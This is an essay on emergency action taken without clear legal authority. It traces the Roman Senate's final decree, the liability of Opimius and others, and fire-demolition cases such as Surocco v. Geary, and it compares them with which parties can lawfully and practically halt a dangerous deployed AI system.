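# Emergency action without legal authority, from the Roman Senate's final decree to the power to halt AI systems

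## Who authorises, who acts and who answers for it

The final decree (*senatus consultum ultimum*) is the modern name for a resolution that the Roman Senate passed in internal crises from 121 BC onwards. It urged the magistrates, Rome's elected office-holders, to see that the state came to no harm. On the prevailing modern reading, the decree changed no law, so a magistrate who killed citizens while acting on it bore the legal risk himself and could stand trial once he had left office.

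The problem behind that arrangement is general. An official or a firm sees a danger, nobody has clear legal power to stop it in time, and a respected body announces that somebody must. This could happen with an AI system already in wide use if it turned out to be dangerous and no statute empowered a regulator or the firm behind it to switch it off. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of that case with the Roman decree, so how much we can learn about one from the other is open to argument. That argument needs a few distinctions, which are easiest to draw from an older and simpler emergency, a fire in a town.

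### The mayor and the burning street

For centuries the surest way to stop a fire in a crowded town was to pull down or blow up the houses in its path so that it couldn't spread. But a person who wrecks somebody else's house ordinarily has to pay for it.

On the first night of the Great Fire of 1666, calmer men pressed Sir Thomas Bludworth, Lord Mayor of London, to demolish the nearest houses at once, according to the Earl of Clarendon, whose account Wilkinson reprinted in *Londina Illustrata*. Bludworth answered that he "durst not do it without the consent of the owners". The fire went on to destroy more than two thirds of the city, and Clarendon thought that demolition at that hour might have prevented much of the loss. An online biography, *Thomas Bloodworth*, adds that without the King's authority the mayor would have had to pay for the rebuilding himself. That would explain his caution,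 but nothing in Clarendon's account confirms it, and Clarendon attributed the refusal to inexperience and fright.

The King's authority did come some hours later. In his diary entry for *Sunday 2 September 1666*, Samuel Pepys, a naval official, warns Charles II that only demolition can stop the fire, and the King sends him to tell the mayor, Bludworth, to "spare no houses". Pepys finds Bludworth exhausted in the street. Bludworth replies that he has already been pulling houses down, but that people will not obey him and the fire spreads faster than he can pull them down. So the lack of authority can have held him back for a night at most, and by the time he had it, he needed men who would obey him.

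A mayor in Bludworth's place might be in any one of four distinct legal positions when he gives the order.

He may have an ordinary power, meaning a standing procedure for dangers of this sort. The *Building Act 1984*, a British statute, provides an example, though for dangerous buildings rather than fires. Under section 77, a local council that thinks a building is dangerous applies to a magistrates' court, which can order the owner to repair the building or, if the owner prefers, demolish it. If the owner does neither in time, the council may do the work itself and charge the owner. The court therefore reviews the case before any work begins, and a council that follows this route faces no compensation claims under the Act, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Dangerous/defective buildings and the role of the local authority*.

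Some emergencies require action before a court can hold a hearing, so legislatures also write statutory exceptions, which make an otherwise unlawful act lawful in a defined emergency. Under section 78 of the same Act, for example, if a building is dangerous and the danger calls for immediate action, the council may take whatever steps are necessary without going to court. It must warn the owner and occupier first only if that is reasonably practicable. If the council later tries to recover its costs, the court must consider whether it could reasonably have used section 77 instead, and if so, the council recovers nothing. The council may also have to compensate people harmed by its action.

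A lawsuit over a fire in New York in December 1835 shows how such an exception protects the person giving the order. The mayor had warehouses blown up under a state law that let him destroy buildings he judged hazardous, and owners of the goods inside sued him personally in New Jersey. In the 1847 opinions in *American Print Works v. Lawrence*, excerpted by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, Chief Justice Green held that the statute had created no new right to destroy houses. Anyone could already do so out of necessity, but might have to pay if a court later found that it had not been necessary. The statute made certain officers' judgment of necessity conclusive, so the mayor was no longer liable if he judged wrongly. Justice Whitehead, concurring, doubted that any officer would take on such a duty if a jury could ruin him on the opinion of bystanders "grown much wiser after".

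An exception applies only when its conditions are met, however. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bowditch v. Boston* (1879), a bankrupt tenant's assignee sought compensation from the city for premises blown up during the fire of November 1872. Massachusetts law required the city to compensate owners only if at least three fire engineers had jointly ordered the demolition of that particular building, which they had not. Instead, the chief engineer had been handing out slips of paper that let the bearer blow up buildings "as his judgment directs". Boston's postmaster, who destroyed this building, carried a slip from him and followed his own discretion. The Court called such a slip an utter nullity, and the assignee, who had put the loss at $70,000, got nothing from the city.

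Suppose next that the mayor has no statute to rely on, but the town council meets, agrees that the situation is desperate and urges him to do whatever is necessary. This is a non-binding emergency mandate, a public body's call for emergency action that creates no legal power or duty. John W. Geary had something close to one on 24 December 1849. He was First Alcalde of San Francisco, a chief magistrate's post left over from Mexican rule, and he blew up Pascal Surocco's house and store to stop a fire. Surocco sued him for $65,000. Geary pleaded, among other things, that he had acted on the "advice and command" of members of the town council, but the trial court still ordered him to pay $7,500.

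Geary won on appeal in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853), but the Supreme Court of California's opinion never mentions the council or its advice. The judges held that no person, official or not, is liable for destroying a house in good faith and under apparent necessity to stop a fire. Without such a necessity, they added, the people responsible would be liable for trespass. The evidence showed that Surocco's house would have burned anyway. Geary's lawyers had argued that an act counts as necessary when "discreet men" who know the circumstances judge it so. On that view, a council's advice could at least serve as evidence. The court did not take up this argument, and held that the person on the spot must go by his own judgment and that "the necessity must be clearly shown".

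The remaining case is the mayor who has no power, no exception and no defence of necessity, perhaps because the house was never in the fire's path, but who blows it up in the honest belief that he is saving the town. If he does so openly and submits to judgment afterwards, his act is extra-legal action. He has broken the law and hopes to be forgiven. The council might ratify the demolition, which means approving afterwards an act that was unauthorised at the time. The legislature might pass an indemnity, which relieves him of liability or pays the damages for him. An immunity, by contrast, is a rule that bars the claim or prosecution against him, whether or not he was in the wrong. He can count on none of these when he blows up the house, unless the law already gives him an immunity.

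The court that later cleared Geary decided that the demolition had been lawful when he carried it out, rather than forgiving an unlawful act. Necessity, like a statutory exception, makes an act lawful when it is done, but it is a rule made by judges, and the person relying on it learns only afterwards whether it covered him.

### Five questions

One can take any of these episodes apart with the same five questions. For San Francisco the answers run as follows.

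- **Who calls for action?** Members of the town council.
- **Who acts?** Geary.
- **Which rule does the act break?** The ordinary rule against destroying another person's property, unless necessity displaces it.
- **Who judges?** A trial court, and then an appeal court that disagreed with it.
- **Who pays?** Surocco.

Once an official is cleared of liability, the people who bear the loss tend to be forgotten. Surocco was carrying his goods out of the house when Geary's demolition stopped him, and he could not recover the value of what he might have saved. In New York, the statute compensated the owners of the buildings but not the owners of the merchandise inside them. Neither court found fault with the mayor, and people who had done nothing wrong bore the loss. Any scheme that encourages officials to act quickly has to address such losses, which is a separate matter from whether the official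 deserves protection.

### The Roman offices

In Rome, the body that called for action and the person who acted were always distinct. Two consuls, elected by the citizens for a single year, headed the state. They held *imperium*, senior magistrates' power of command, and each could block the other. In practice, nobody could bring a consul to trial during his year in office, but afterwards he was a private citizen and could be prosecuted. In a passage reprinted in Novo Scriptorium's *The Roman Constitution* (2020), the Greek historian Polybius wrote that consuls had to stay on good terms with the people partly because, when they left office, they had to account to them for what they had done.

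Inside the city, a citizen could appeal to the people against a magistrate's punishment, above all flogging or execution. This right, called *provocatio*, limited a consul's power of command. The tribunes backed it up. The plebeians, or common people, elected ten of them each year, and each could veto a magistrate's act or a decree of the Senate. A tribune was sacrosanct, which meant that the plebeians had sworn to kill anyone who harmed him.

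One of these tribunes, Gaius Gracchus, tightened the rule in 123 BC with a law against the capital punishment of a citizen without the people's order. Plutarch, in *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus*, describes it as a law that exposed a magistrate to public prosecution if he had banished a citizen without trial. The two descriptions are more compatible than they seem, because the Latin word *caput* covered a citizen's civic standing as well as his life. Most importantly, the law made the magistrate personally liable, and it had an immediate effect. As consul in 132 BC, Popillius had banished supporters of Gaius's dead brother, Tiberius (Plutarch mistakenly calls Popillius a praetor, the rank below). He now left Italy without waiting for his trial.

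The Senate was a council made up largely of former magistrates. It managed the treasury and foreign affairs and in practice steered the government, but it did not make laws. Its decrees were recommendations to magistrates and were never legally binding. The Senate's *auctoritas*, or standing, made them very hard to ignore, and magistrates nearly always complied. No court could hold the Senate responsible for bad or illegal advice, so the magistrate who followed it answered for what he did.

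The Senate came to want something stronger than ordinary advice because of two gaps in this system. Rome had no police force and no standing army in the city, so a consul who faced an armed crowd had to raise a force from whoever would follow him and use it against people who held the right of appeal. The Republic had once met such crises through a regular constitutional office, the dictator, who held sweeping powers for a short term, but by 121 BC it had not appointed one for about eighty years.

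### Switching off an AI system

A deployed AI system usually involves several parties, and which of them has the power to stop it depends on what needs stopping. The developer builds the model, the trained program that produces the answers. The deployer uses the model in a product or organisation. A cloud host owns the data centres where the model runs, and a regulator is a public authority with legal powers over some of the others. One company can have more than one role; large developers, for example, generally sell services of their own.

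Suppose a pharmacy chain offers customers an advice service, built on another company's model and running on machines rented from a third, and the service begins to recommend dangerous doses. Suspending an account would help if one person were misusing the service, but not if the advice were bad for everyone. The chain could halt the service, which would affect only its own customers. The developer could halt the model, but that would also stop every other product built on it, including those that were working properly. The cloud host could cut off the machines without knowing much about what runs on them. An override would change or restrict what the system does without stopping it, for instance by blocking all questions about doses.

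The right to stop a system and the ability to do so often belong to different parties. A regulator may have the legal power but no access to the controls, which may be held by a cloud host that has the right to use them only as its contracts allow. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained program), anyone may be running a copy, and switching off the developer's servers does not stop those copies.

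An operator can usually restore a halted system the next day, while Surocco's house was gone for good. This favours acting early, since a mistaken halt should do less harm than a mistaken demolition, though how much less depends on who was relying on the system. A customer who waits a day for advice about vitamins loses very little, but a hospital that had built its night shift around the same model might have a claim worth bringing and would need to know who was liable.

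## What the Senate's final decree said and what it changed in law

In October 63 BC, when the Roman Senate heard that the failed politician Catiline was plotting to seize power, it resolved that the consuls should see to it that the state came to no harm (*darent operam consules ne quid res publica detrimenti caperet*). Even this central clause of the final decree had no fixed wording. Appel (2012), in *Pompeius Magnus*, gives three interchangeable Latin verbs for "see to it", and the Senate addressed different officials in different crises.

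*Le senatus consultum ultimum* (Giovannini 2012) collects many of the surviving wordings. In 121 BC the Senate addressed a single consul, Lucius Opimius. In 100 BC it asked both consuls to preserve the power and majesty of the Roman people, with the help of whichever tribunes and praetors (magistrates one rank below consul) they wanted. In 52 BC Rome had no consuls, so the Senate called on the tribunes, the general Pompey and an *interrex*, a caretaker with a five-day term. None of these texts mentions suspending a law or killing anyone, or sets a date for the emergency to end.

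The Romans had no name for such a decree. The modern name, *senatus consultum ultimum*, comes from Julius Caesar's *Civil War* (1.5), where he says that the Senate, voting against him on 7 January 49 BC, resorted to *illud extremum atque ultimum senatus consultum*, "that extreme and final decree of the Senate". By "final" he meant a last resort. Guarino (1991), in *Extremum atque ultimum*, thought the phrase ruled out any official title. Buongiorno (2020), in *Cesare, Publilio Siro e la (ultima) necessitas*, goes further and opens by declaring that the *senatus consultum ultimum* does not exist. He argues that the sources record separate resolutions, which later scholars grouped under one label because they find classification comforting. The Roman historian Livy had already made the decrees look more uniform by putting the formula into one of 464 BC, more than three centuries before its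 first secure use. Buongiorno treats this as a plain anachronism.

### How a decree came about

A consul began the process. Sallust writes in *Catiline's War*, 29, that Cicero, consul in 63 BC, could no longer protect the city by his own efforts and had no reliable information about the rebel army gathering outside it, so he formally put the matter to the Senate.

The senators could do very little without a willing consul. In 133 BC the chief priest, Scipio Nasica, demanded that the consul Mucius Scaevola save the state by destroying the tribune Tiberius Gracchus. Scaevola replied that he would not be the first to use force and would not kill a citizen without trial. Nasica then called on everyone who wished the Republic well to follow him, and senators armed with clubs killed Tiberius and many of his supporters. Because the consul had refused to act, historians usually count the decree against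 Tiberius's brother Gaius, in 121 BC, as the first.

If the consul did bring a proposal, the Senate voted on it. Buongiorno infers that the debate was short, or at least that it left the magistrate's draft unchanged. The Senate and the consul were still distinct, but the Senate's call for the consul to act would then have come at his own request and probably in his own words.

Appel holds that the magistrates then chose the means, because nobody could predict how the people under threat would react. Giovannini objects that the Senate never left the consuls free to act as they chose. In every case he lists, it issued precise military instructions with the decree or after it. In 63 BC, for example, it sent two proconsuls (former consuls who still held commands) and two praetors to different parts of Italy, authorised the praetors to raise troops if necessary and arranged for a watch in the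 city. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a consul who is told where to send soldiers must still decide what to do with the people those soldiers catch.

Even after the Senate passed the decree, a consul had to raise his own force. In 100 BC the consuls ordered everyone who wanted the Republic safe to take up arms and follow them, and handed out weapons from the public arsenals. If nobody had followed them, they would have been no better off than Bludworth during the Great Fire of London.

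He also had to deal with the tribunes and their vetoes. The historian Andrew Lintott suggested that the decree may have discouraged them from intervening. In 52 and 49 BC the Senate listed the tribunes among the officials it called on. In 49 BC these included tribunes friendly to Caesar, who vetoed the decree, but the Senate ignored them. According to Caesar, whose account *Coronavirus in the U.S* (DeLong, 2020) reprints in English, the tribunes had no chance to protest at the threat to themselves or to keep even their veto. According to Cicero, they left Rome without anyone using violence against them.

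Another veto failed the following year. Pókecz Kovács (2014), in *Economic Crisis and Senatus Consultum Ultimum (48 and 47 BC)*, describes how the Senate barred a praetor, Caelius Rufus, from public business after he had stirred up debtors against the government. A tribune vetoed the resolution, but it stayed in force because of the Senate's *auctoritas*, and the consul then obtained the final decree. Under the ordinary rules, a veto should have stopped the Senate in both years. The failed vetoes are good evidence of how much the Senate's standing could achieve in practice, but they can't show that the Senate was legally entitled to go ahead.

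### The uses from 121 to 40 BC

Scholars disagree on how many decrees there were. Giovannini counts seven, and Golden (2013), in *Crisis Management during the Roman Republic*, examines ten. A list that includes the doubtful cases has thirteen.

| Year (BC) | Target | Where the danger lay | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 121 | Gaius Gracchus and Fulvius Flaccus | Armed followers in the city | Secure |
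| 100 | Saturninus, a tribune, and Glaucia, a praetor | Armed occupation of the Capitol | Secure |
| 83 | Sulla | An army returning to Italy | Doubtful: one brief, muddled account |
| 77 | Lepidus, consul the year before | An army marching on Rome | Secure |
| 63 | Catiline | A plot in the city and an army in Etruria | Secure |
| 62 | Metellus Nepos, a tribune, and Caesar, a praetor | Violence over a bill in the city | Accepted, but not on Giovannini's list |
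| 52 | No single person | Riots after the murder of the politician Clodius | Secure |
| 49 | Caesar | An army in his province | Secure |
| 48 | Caelius Rufus, a praetor | Agitation over debt in the city | Accepted, but not on Giovannini's list |
| 47 | Dolabella, a tribune | Seizure of the Forum over debt | Accepted, but not on Giovannini's list |
| 43 | Mark Antony | An army in northern Italy | Doubtful, though Giovannini accepts it |
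| 43 | Octavian, the future emperor Augustus | An army marching on Rome | Accepted, but not on Giovannini's list |
| 40 | Salvidienus Rufus, a general | None in the city; Octavian wanted him condemned | Last recorded use |

In 121 BC the Senate used the decree against an armed crowd inside Rome. In 77 BC it used much the same words against a man who had been consul a few months earlier and was bringing an army to the city, and in the 40s BC against commanders whose troops were better than any it could raise. The decree could not make up for weaker troops. When Octavian marched on Rome in 43 BC, the Senate told the praetor in charge of the city to defend it, but his soldiers soon joined Octavian.

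Many of the targets held office, so the Senate was often backing one magistrate against another. Golden suggests that the decree may have been meant for such deadlocks, because the Republic no longer had a magistrate whose decisions nobody could challenge.

### Sallust's claim

The best ancient evidence that the decree changed the law is a sentence in Sallust. After reporting the vote of 63 BC, he writes that by Roman custom the Senate gives a magistrate the greatest power through this decree. The magistrate may raise an army, wage war, use any kind of compulsion on allies and citizens, and hold supreme command and jurisdiction at home and in the field. Without the decree, Sallust adds, a consul has no right to do any of this unless the people order it.

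Most of Sallust's sentence cannot be right as it stands, because consuls already held command and jurisdiction, which the people had given them by electing them. One would expect Sallust to know this, since he had been a praetor and had lived through several of these crises. Giovannini calls the claim an aberration. Pierre Willems, a nineteenth-century scholar, suspected that somebody had tampered with the text, while Guarino preferred to think that Sallust knew little law and got carried away by his own prose.

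Guarino also tried a more charitable reading, based on the verb *permittitur*. Rolfe translates it as "conferred", and Watson's older version, published as Sallust's *Catilinae Coniuratio*, has "granted", but the Latin can also mean leaving somebody free to act. A consul normally consulted the Senate before each important step, and on this reading the Senate was approving in advance whatever he would do with powers he already had. The reading works until the last clause, about the order of the people, where Guarino abandons it.

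He does make one important exception. A consul who wanted to put a citizen to death did need an order from the people, because of *provocatio* and Gaius Gracchus's law of 123 BC. So Sallust may have been exaggerating something real. Even then, his claim fails to explain how the Senate's decree could meet this requirement, since it was not an order from the people.

### Support without power

Guarino argues that the decree left a consul's legal powers unchanged. He relies on a maxim of Roman law that nobody can transfer to another a greater right than he has himself. The Senate had no supreme command to hand over and could not make or unmake laws.

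Older scholars who gave the decree more weight mostly argued from necessity. Theodor Mommsen, the leading nineteenth-century historian of Rome, thought that the emergency excused a temporary suspension of legal process. Gerhard Plaumann, whose 1913 study calls the decree a "quasi-dictatorship" in its title, agreed, and added that a vote of the Senate made such a suspension less arbitrary. On this view, the consul's position is roughly the same as Geary's in San Francisco. The danger justifies him if anything does, and the council's advice is at most evidence that the danger was real.

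More recent writers have tried to explain what the Senate contributed, if not legal power. Lintott interprets the vote as a signal that the Senate supported the consul's measures and believed that the safety of the state called for steps outside the law. Fred Drogula, in his 2015 book on Roman commanders, treats it as a promise that the Senate would put its prestige behind the magistrate if he were later prosecuted. Golden denies that it brought any additional powers, liberties or immunities and calls it "a public statement by the senate that an emergency existed". Christoph Lundgreen thinks historians should study it as political rhetoric rather than as a question of law. Michèle Lowrie, whom Appel quotes with approval, finds its legality "not so much questionable as irrelevant", since the Senate was only giving advice.

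Drogula's earlier work fits this group less well. In 2007 he suggested that the Senate might have been telling the consuls to ignore the laws and use their military command inside the city boundary, where it would override every other magistrate, including the tribunes. That would explain why vetoes failed. But the decree would still be only an instruction, and Guarino's maxim would apply to it too.

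The handbooks also overstate how clearly one view has prevailed. In 2012 Giovannini described almost the opposite view as the general opinion, namely that the decree took away the *provocatio* of supposed enemies of the state, so that magistrates could execute them without trial. He listed both Plaumann and Lintott among its supporters. Some of this disagreement is probably about words. A citizen surrounded by a consul's men has lost the benefit of his right of appeal whether or not the right has lapsed in law, and a historian who writes that the decree "removed" it may mean only that. Buongiorno, for example, writes that magistrates gained freedom to act while *provocatio* and the tribunes' veto shrank, although he doubts that these decrees ever formed a single institution.

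The magistrates' behaviour is a better guide than the labels. Guarino points out that Cicero had his decree by about 21 October 63 BC, yet he did not make his first speech against Catiline until 8 November, and he let him leave Rome unharmed. On 5 December, with several conspirators under arrest, Cicero went back to the Senate to ask what to do with them. A consul who believed he already had full powers over citizens' lives would hardly have needed to ask. The legal historian Umberto Vincenti replies that Cicero may have been unsure only whether the emergency still existed once the men were in custody. Guarino accepts that this is possible but finds it odd that a man with full powers should still treat the Senate as the body to consult.

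Pompey's conduct in 52 BC also suggests that the decree did not set ordinary law aside. The Senate named him in its decree and told him to levy troops throughout Italy, which he did. But Appel notes that he stayed outside the city boundary, because a proconsul who crossed it lost his command. If the decree had suspended ordinary law, he should have been able to cross and keep his command. Pompey took no decisive measures until the Senate had arranged for him to become sole consul, an office with real powers. He then proposed new laws against violence and electoral bribery. Appel concludes that Pompey had wanted a specific power all along, which even an extraordinary decree could not give him.

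Giovannini argues that the decree was a call to arms and had nothing to do with trials or appeals. The Senate used it to order citizens to fight, and if necessary kill, other citizens who were armed and threatening Rome. Giovannini also argues that captured conspirators were protected by a rule against executing anyone without trial, not by *provocatio*. Livy reports only three actual appeals under *provocatio*, and all of them arose when somebody disobeyed a superior, such as a cavalry commander who had joined battle against a dictator's orders. The people settled each quarrel and tried nobody. Both protections went back to the Twelve Tables, Rome's first written laws, but they guarded against different abuses. The Senate's call to arms did not affect the rule about trials.

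This accounts well for the difference between men who died fighting and men whom a consul executed in prison. But three appeals are too little evidence for redefining *provocatio*, and the call to arms does not fit every case. Giovannini leaves out the decree of 48 BC. According to Pókecz Kovács, the consul Servilius Isauricus used it against Caelius as a constitutional alternative to open violence. Isauricus suspended Caelius from his functions and broke his chair of office. Pókecz Kovács takes the older view that the decree empowered the consul to disregard constitutional limits.

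On balance, the case that the decree did not change the law is strong. It explains why Cicero and Pompey behaved as they did, and it does not require the Senate to have granted powers it never had. It remains uncertain whether Romans of the time distinguished law from political support as sharply as modern lawyers do. Rome had no written constitution, and a practice could become a rule if enough people came to treat it as binding. Guarino thinks the decree was developing into an institution of this kind but never became one.

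### Whether liability moved

Mark Wilson, in his 2021 book on the Roman dictatorship, writes that by urging the magistrates to act without specifying how, the Senate pinned all legal liability on them. Others sometimes say that the decree shifted liability onto the magistrate, which is less precise because it implies that somebody else was liable before, and it is hard to find anybody who was.

The decree did not change who was liable for killing a citizen without trial. A consul who did so in 122 BC, before the Senate had passed any such decree, would have broken Gaius Gracchus's law and could have faced prosecution on leaving office. A consul who did the same in 120 BC with the Senate's encouragement would have broken the same law. Giovannini would name a different rule, the ban on execution without trial, but that was also in force long before 121 BC, and it was Scaevola's reason for refusing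 to act in 133 BC. Senators were not liable for bad advice either before or after the vote.

The decree made the consul much more likely to use force, and so to do something he might later have to answer for, as Opimius, Cicero and others did. It probably also improved his chances in court, because he could point to the Senate's judgment that the state was in danger and expect powerful friends to speak for him. If Drogula is right about the Senate's promise of support, the decree may even have reduced the risk of acting, though it offered no guarantee.

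Wilson's word "pinned" is still partly right, because the vagueness of the formula mattered. The decree asked the consul only to keep the state from harm, so he had to decide whether that meant killing anyone, and the Senate could say afterwards that he had gone too far. Disowning him would have been awkward if the Senate had voted to kill certain named men. Cicero may well have returned to the Senate in December to get that kind of specific vote. Giovannini observes that when Cicero later defended the executions, he always relied on the vote of 5 December and never on the October decree.

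### Dictators, public enemies and other emergency measures

The Republic had stronger tools than the final decree. The oldest was the dictator, whom a consul appointed, usually on the Senate's advice, to deal with a particular need such as a war or a revolt. Guarino thinks it matters that the Senate, even at the height of its influence, could not create a dictator by its own vote and needed a consul willing to appoint one. Once appointed, the dictator had no equal colleague to block him, and custom required him to resign as soon as he had dealt with the problem. The final decree gave the consuls no new office, did not stop them from obstructing each other, and did not specify when they had to stop using it.

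Mommsen, in his history of Rome, reproduced by Ellopos, thought that the decree filled the dictator's place only very imperfectly. Golden's 2008 dissertation, *Emergency measures*, describes how a single official managed each crisis in the early Republic until the Senate, as its standing grew, took the lead. When the Senate could not settle quarrels within the ruling class, it used the decree to hand the initiative back to the magistrates. After Caesar was killed for making himself dictator for life, the *lex Antonia* abolished the dictatorship. *El fin de la dictadura en Roma* notes that this was one of the few times the Romans formally abolished a magistracy by law. The final decree fell out of use without needing to be repealed.

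The Senate could also declare a *tumultus*, an emergency close to Rome. Golden thinks this had more legal effect than the final decree, because it let magistrates conscript men who were normally exempt. Public and commercial business was usually then suspended so that everyone could attend to the crisis.

The Senate could also declare a person a public enemy (*hostis*), which meant treating him as a foreign enemy who no longer had a citizen's protections. The final decree, by contrast, was addressed to magistrates and usually didn't name the danger. The Senate could use both, as it did in 63 BC, when it passed the final decree in October and declared Catiline and his ally Manlius public enemies some weeks later, after Catiline had left to join the rebel army. In 48 BC it acted against Caelius in the city and also declared a public enemy of his ally Milo, who was raising a revolt in southern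 Italy. It announced that it would regard anyone who helped Milo as a traitor.

A declaration of this kind made it much clearer to the commander in the field whom he might kill. The Senate may have had no better right to strip a man of citizenship than to suspend *provocatio*, and Guarino's maxim seems to apply to both. But the declaration at least identified the person, so everyone, including him, could know his legal status.

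### Caesar's objection

In the *Civil War* (1.7), Caesar argues that circumstances in 49 BC did not justify the decree the Senate had just passed against him. He does not deny that the Senate could pass such a decree, although he was about to start a civil war in response and had every reason to deny it. He says the Senate had previously called the people to arms in this way only because of ruinous laws, violence by tribunes or a revolt in which the people had seized the temples and the high ground. He gives the Gracchi and Saturninus as examples and insists that nothing of the sort had happened this time, or even been thought of.

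Vincenti took the word "whenever" to show that Caesar recognised a settled constitutional practice. Guarino accepts the practice but not the word "constitutional". He thinks Caesar left the decree's legality unchallenged because it had never occurred to him that legality was the issue. Buongiorno connects the passage with Caesar's speech in the Senate in December 63 BC, in which he reportedly argued that killing eminent men without trial was neither traditional nor just except in extreme necessity. On both occasions Caesar's test was whether there was a concrete and immediate danger. By applying this test, he limited the decree but also conceded that a magistrate could act when the danger was real enough.

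His history was also selective. The Senate had moved against Lepidus in 77 BC and Catiline in 63 BC when each had an army outside Rome, so it did not need a mob on the Capitol to act. Caesar's own side kept using the decree once it controlled the city. Caesar's fellow consul, Isauricus, obtained it against Caelius in 48 BC. A year later the Senate passed another against Dolabella, who was trying to force through a law cancelling all debts. Caesar's deputy, Mark Antony, sent troops into the Forum, where they reportedly killed eight hundred citizens.

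## What happened to the Romans who acted on the decree

If the final decree left a consul as liable as before, his risk depended on whether anyone prosecuted him and on who judged the case. McKnight (2017) explains in *Offences Against the Res Publica* that once a consul had left office, a prosecutor could charge him before the people in assembly with exceeding or abusing his powers, and that the penalty ranged from a fine to a capital sentence. The people in assembly also elected magistrates and passed laws, so if a consul had used force against a popular politician, that politician's voters might judge him.

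### Scipio Nasica

The first of these killings came before the decree existed. In 133 BC, after the consul Scaevola refused to use force against Tiberius Gracchus, Nasica, who was chief priest but held no magistracy, led the senators who clubbed Tiberius to death. In his first speech against Catiline (*In Catilinam*), Cicero stressed that Nasica had acted as a private citizen and asked why consuls should do less.

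Nobody put Nasica on trial, so he never had to make a formal defence, though a traditional one was available. McKnight describes a belief, based on stories from the early Republic, that a magistrate or even a private citizen might lawfully use violence to protect the state's essential interests. The clearest examples were men who had killed a citizen for trying to make himself king. When Tiberius put his hand to his head, apparently to show that his life was in danger, his enemies told the Senate that he was asking for a crown. Scaevola himself later defended the killing in the Senate. Cicero writes in *De Oratore* that when a hostile tribune named Carbo asked the general Scipio Aemilianus about the killing, Scipio answered that Tiberius seemed to have been "lawfully put to death".

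According to Plutarch's *Tiberius and Caius Gracchus*, ordinary Romans shouted at Nasica wherever he went and called him a tyrant who had murdered a sacrosanct man in a holy place. He left Italy secretly, although his priestly duties required him to stay, and died soon afterwards at Pergamum in Asia Minor. He had in effect been exiled without a verdict, and no court or assembly had decided whether a private person could lawfully do what he did.

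Tiberius's supporters fared much worse. According to Plutarch's *Life of Tiberius Gracchus, 20*, the victors banished some of his friends without trial, executed others, and shut a man named Gaius Villius in a cage with vipers. Gaius Gracchus aimed his law of 123 BC at such punishments, and the law drove Popillius out of Italy.

### Opimius

In 121 BC Gaius Gracchus and his ally Fulvius Flaccus, a former consul, occupied the Aventine hill with armed followers after a violent protest over the repeal of one of their laws. Flaccus sent his younger son to the Forum with a herald's wand to ask for terms. According to Plutarch (*Life of Caius Gracchus*, 16), most of the boy's audience were willing to listen, but Opimius, the consul to whom the Senate had addressed its decree, told him that the men on the hill should come down and "surrender themselves for trial, like citizens amenable to the laws".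 Opimius then attacked. Flaccus and his elder son died, and Gaius had his own servant kill him.

The killing continued after the fighting stopped. Opimius set up an inquiry that sentenced Gaius's captured supporters to death without letting them appeal to the people, and other prisoners had no hearing. Flaccus's younger son had taken no part in the battle and was already under arrest when it began, but Opimius's side killed him too. They sold the dead men's property, forbade the widows to mourn and took the dowry of Gaius's wife, Licinia.

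Plutarch writes in *Life of Caius Gracchus, Chapter 18* that Opimius put 3,000 citizens to death without trial, besides Gaius and Flaccus. The same figure survives as the total number of bodies thrown into the Tiber, which would include men who fell in the battle, so it is impossible to tell how many died fighting and how many Opimius executed. The law treated these deaths very differently. A man who had taken up arms against the consul had little ground to object to being killed without trial, but a prisoner no longer threatened anyone, and Gaius's own law forbade a magistrate to execute him without the people's order.

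In 120 BC, after Opimius had left office, a tribune named Decius prosecuted him before the people for killing citizens without trial. Carbo, who was now consul, defended him, having changed sides since he questioned Scipio Aemilianus. Neither man's speech survives. The arguments come from two works on oratory in which Cicero uses the case as an example of a dispute where both sides agree on the facts. He wrote them more than sixty years after the trial, though the orator Marcus Antonius, who is the speaker in *De Oratore*, says he heard Carbo himself.

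On this account, Carbo did not dispute how Gaius had died, but argued that the killing was lawful because Opimius had called the people to arms under a decree of the Senate and had killed Gaius for the good of the Republic. Decius replied that no decree could authorise what the laws forbade. The people therefore had to decide whether the Senate's decree had authorised Opimius to kill Gaius.

Cicero sets out the same dispute differently in *De Partitione Oratoria*. Opimius pleads that he acted lawfully, for everyone's safety and to preserve the state. Decius answers that Opimius had no right to kill even the most wicked citizen without a trial. The question is now whether a consul may save the state by killing a man who is overthrowing it but whom no court has condemned.

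The second version leaves out the Senate, and Cicero does not seem to notice how much that changes. If the decree justified the killing, a later consul would need a vote of the Senate and would be safe once he had it. If the danger justified it, he could act without a vote, as Nasica had, but a vote would not protect him if the danger turned out to be slight. The California judges who cleared Geary took the second view when they ignored the town council's advice. The Romans who acquitted Opimius may have held either view, or both.

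Cicero also preserves some of the supporting arguments. One was that Opimius had to obey the Senate, because setting up some other authority would have been haughty and relying on his own judgment would have been arrogant. This leaves out the option of obeying the Senate within the law, by arresting the leaders and putting them on trial, which is what Opimius had told Flaccus's son he wanted. Carbo himself used a pun, arguing that a consul is a man who consults the good of his country and that Opimius had done just that. A third argument was that if Gracchus's conduct was detestable, Opimius's must have been glorious.

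All these arguments concern the death of Gaius, which came at the end of a battle. Cicero does not report what Carbo said about the prisoners, whose deaths must have been much harder to justify. Decius may well have emphasized them. Cicero may have simplified the case because a single famous victim made a neater exercise for students of oratory.

The people acquitted Opimius. In *De Oratore*, Antonius says the general question was whether a man deserves punishment for killing a citizen under a Senate decree when the laws did not permit it. A voter who saw the case that way could accept that Opimius had broken the law and still acquit him, which is close to what later theorists call ratification. Politics probably mattered at least as much. Many of Gaius's supporters were dead, and Plutarch describes the people of that time as "humble and cowed". At about the same time, the people voted to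 bring Popillius home.

The young orator Crassus prosecuted Carbo the following year and told him that nobody would think him a good citizen for having defended Opimius. Carbo killed himself. Opimius later took a bribe from the Numidian king Jugurtha while on an embassy to him. According to Plutarch, he was convicted of this and spent his old age in disgrace. But nobody reversed his earlier acquittal, and it became a precedent. A later consul who used force under the final decree could reasonably expect to escape punishment, whether or not it was legal.

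### Marius and Rabirius

In 100 BC the consuls Marius and Valerius Flaccus used the decree against the tribune Saturninus and the praetor Glaucia, who had seized the Capitol. The besieged men surrendered after Marius promised not to execute them without trial. He locked them in the Senate house, where a mob killed them. A slave named Scaeva won his freedom for killing Saturninus, according to Cicero's defence speech *Pro C. Rabirio Perduellionis Reo*, given 37 years later.

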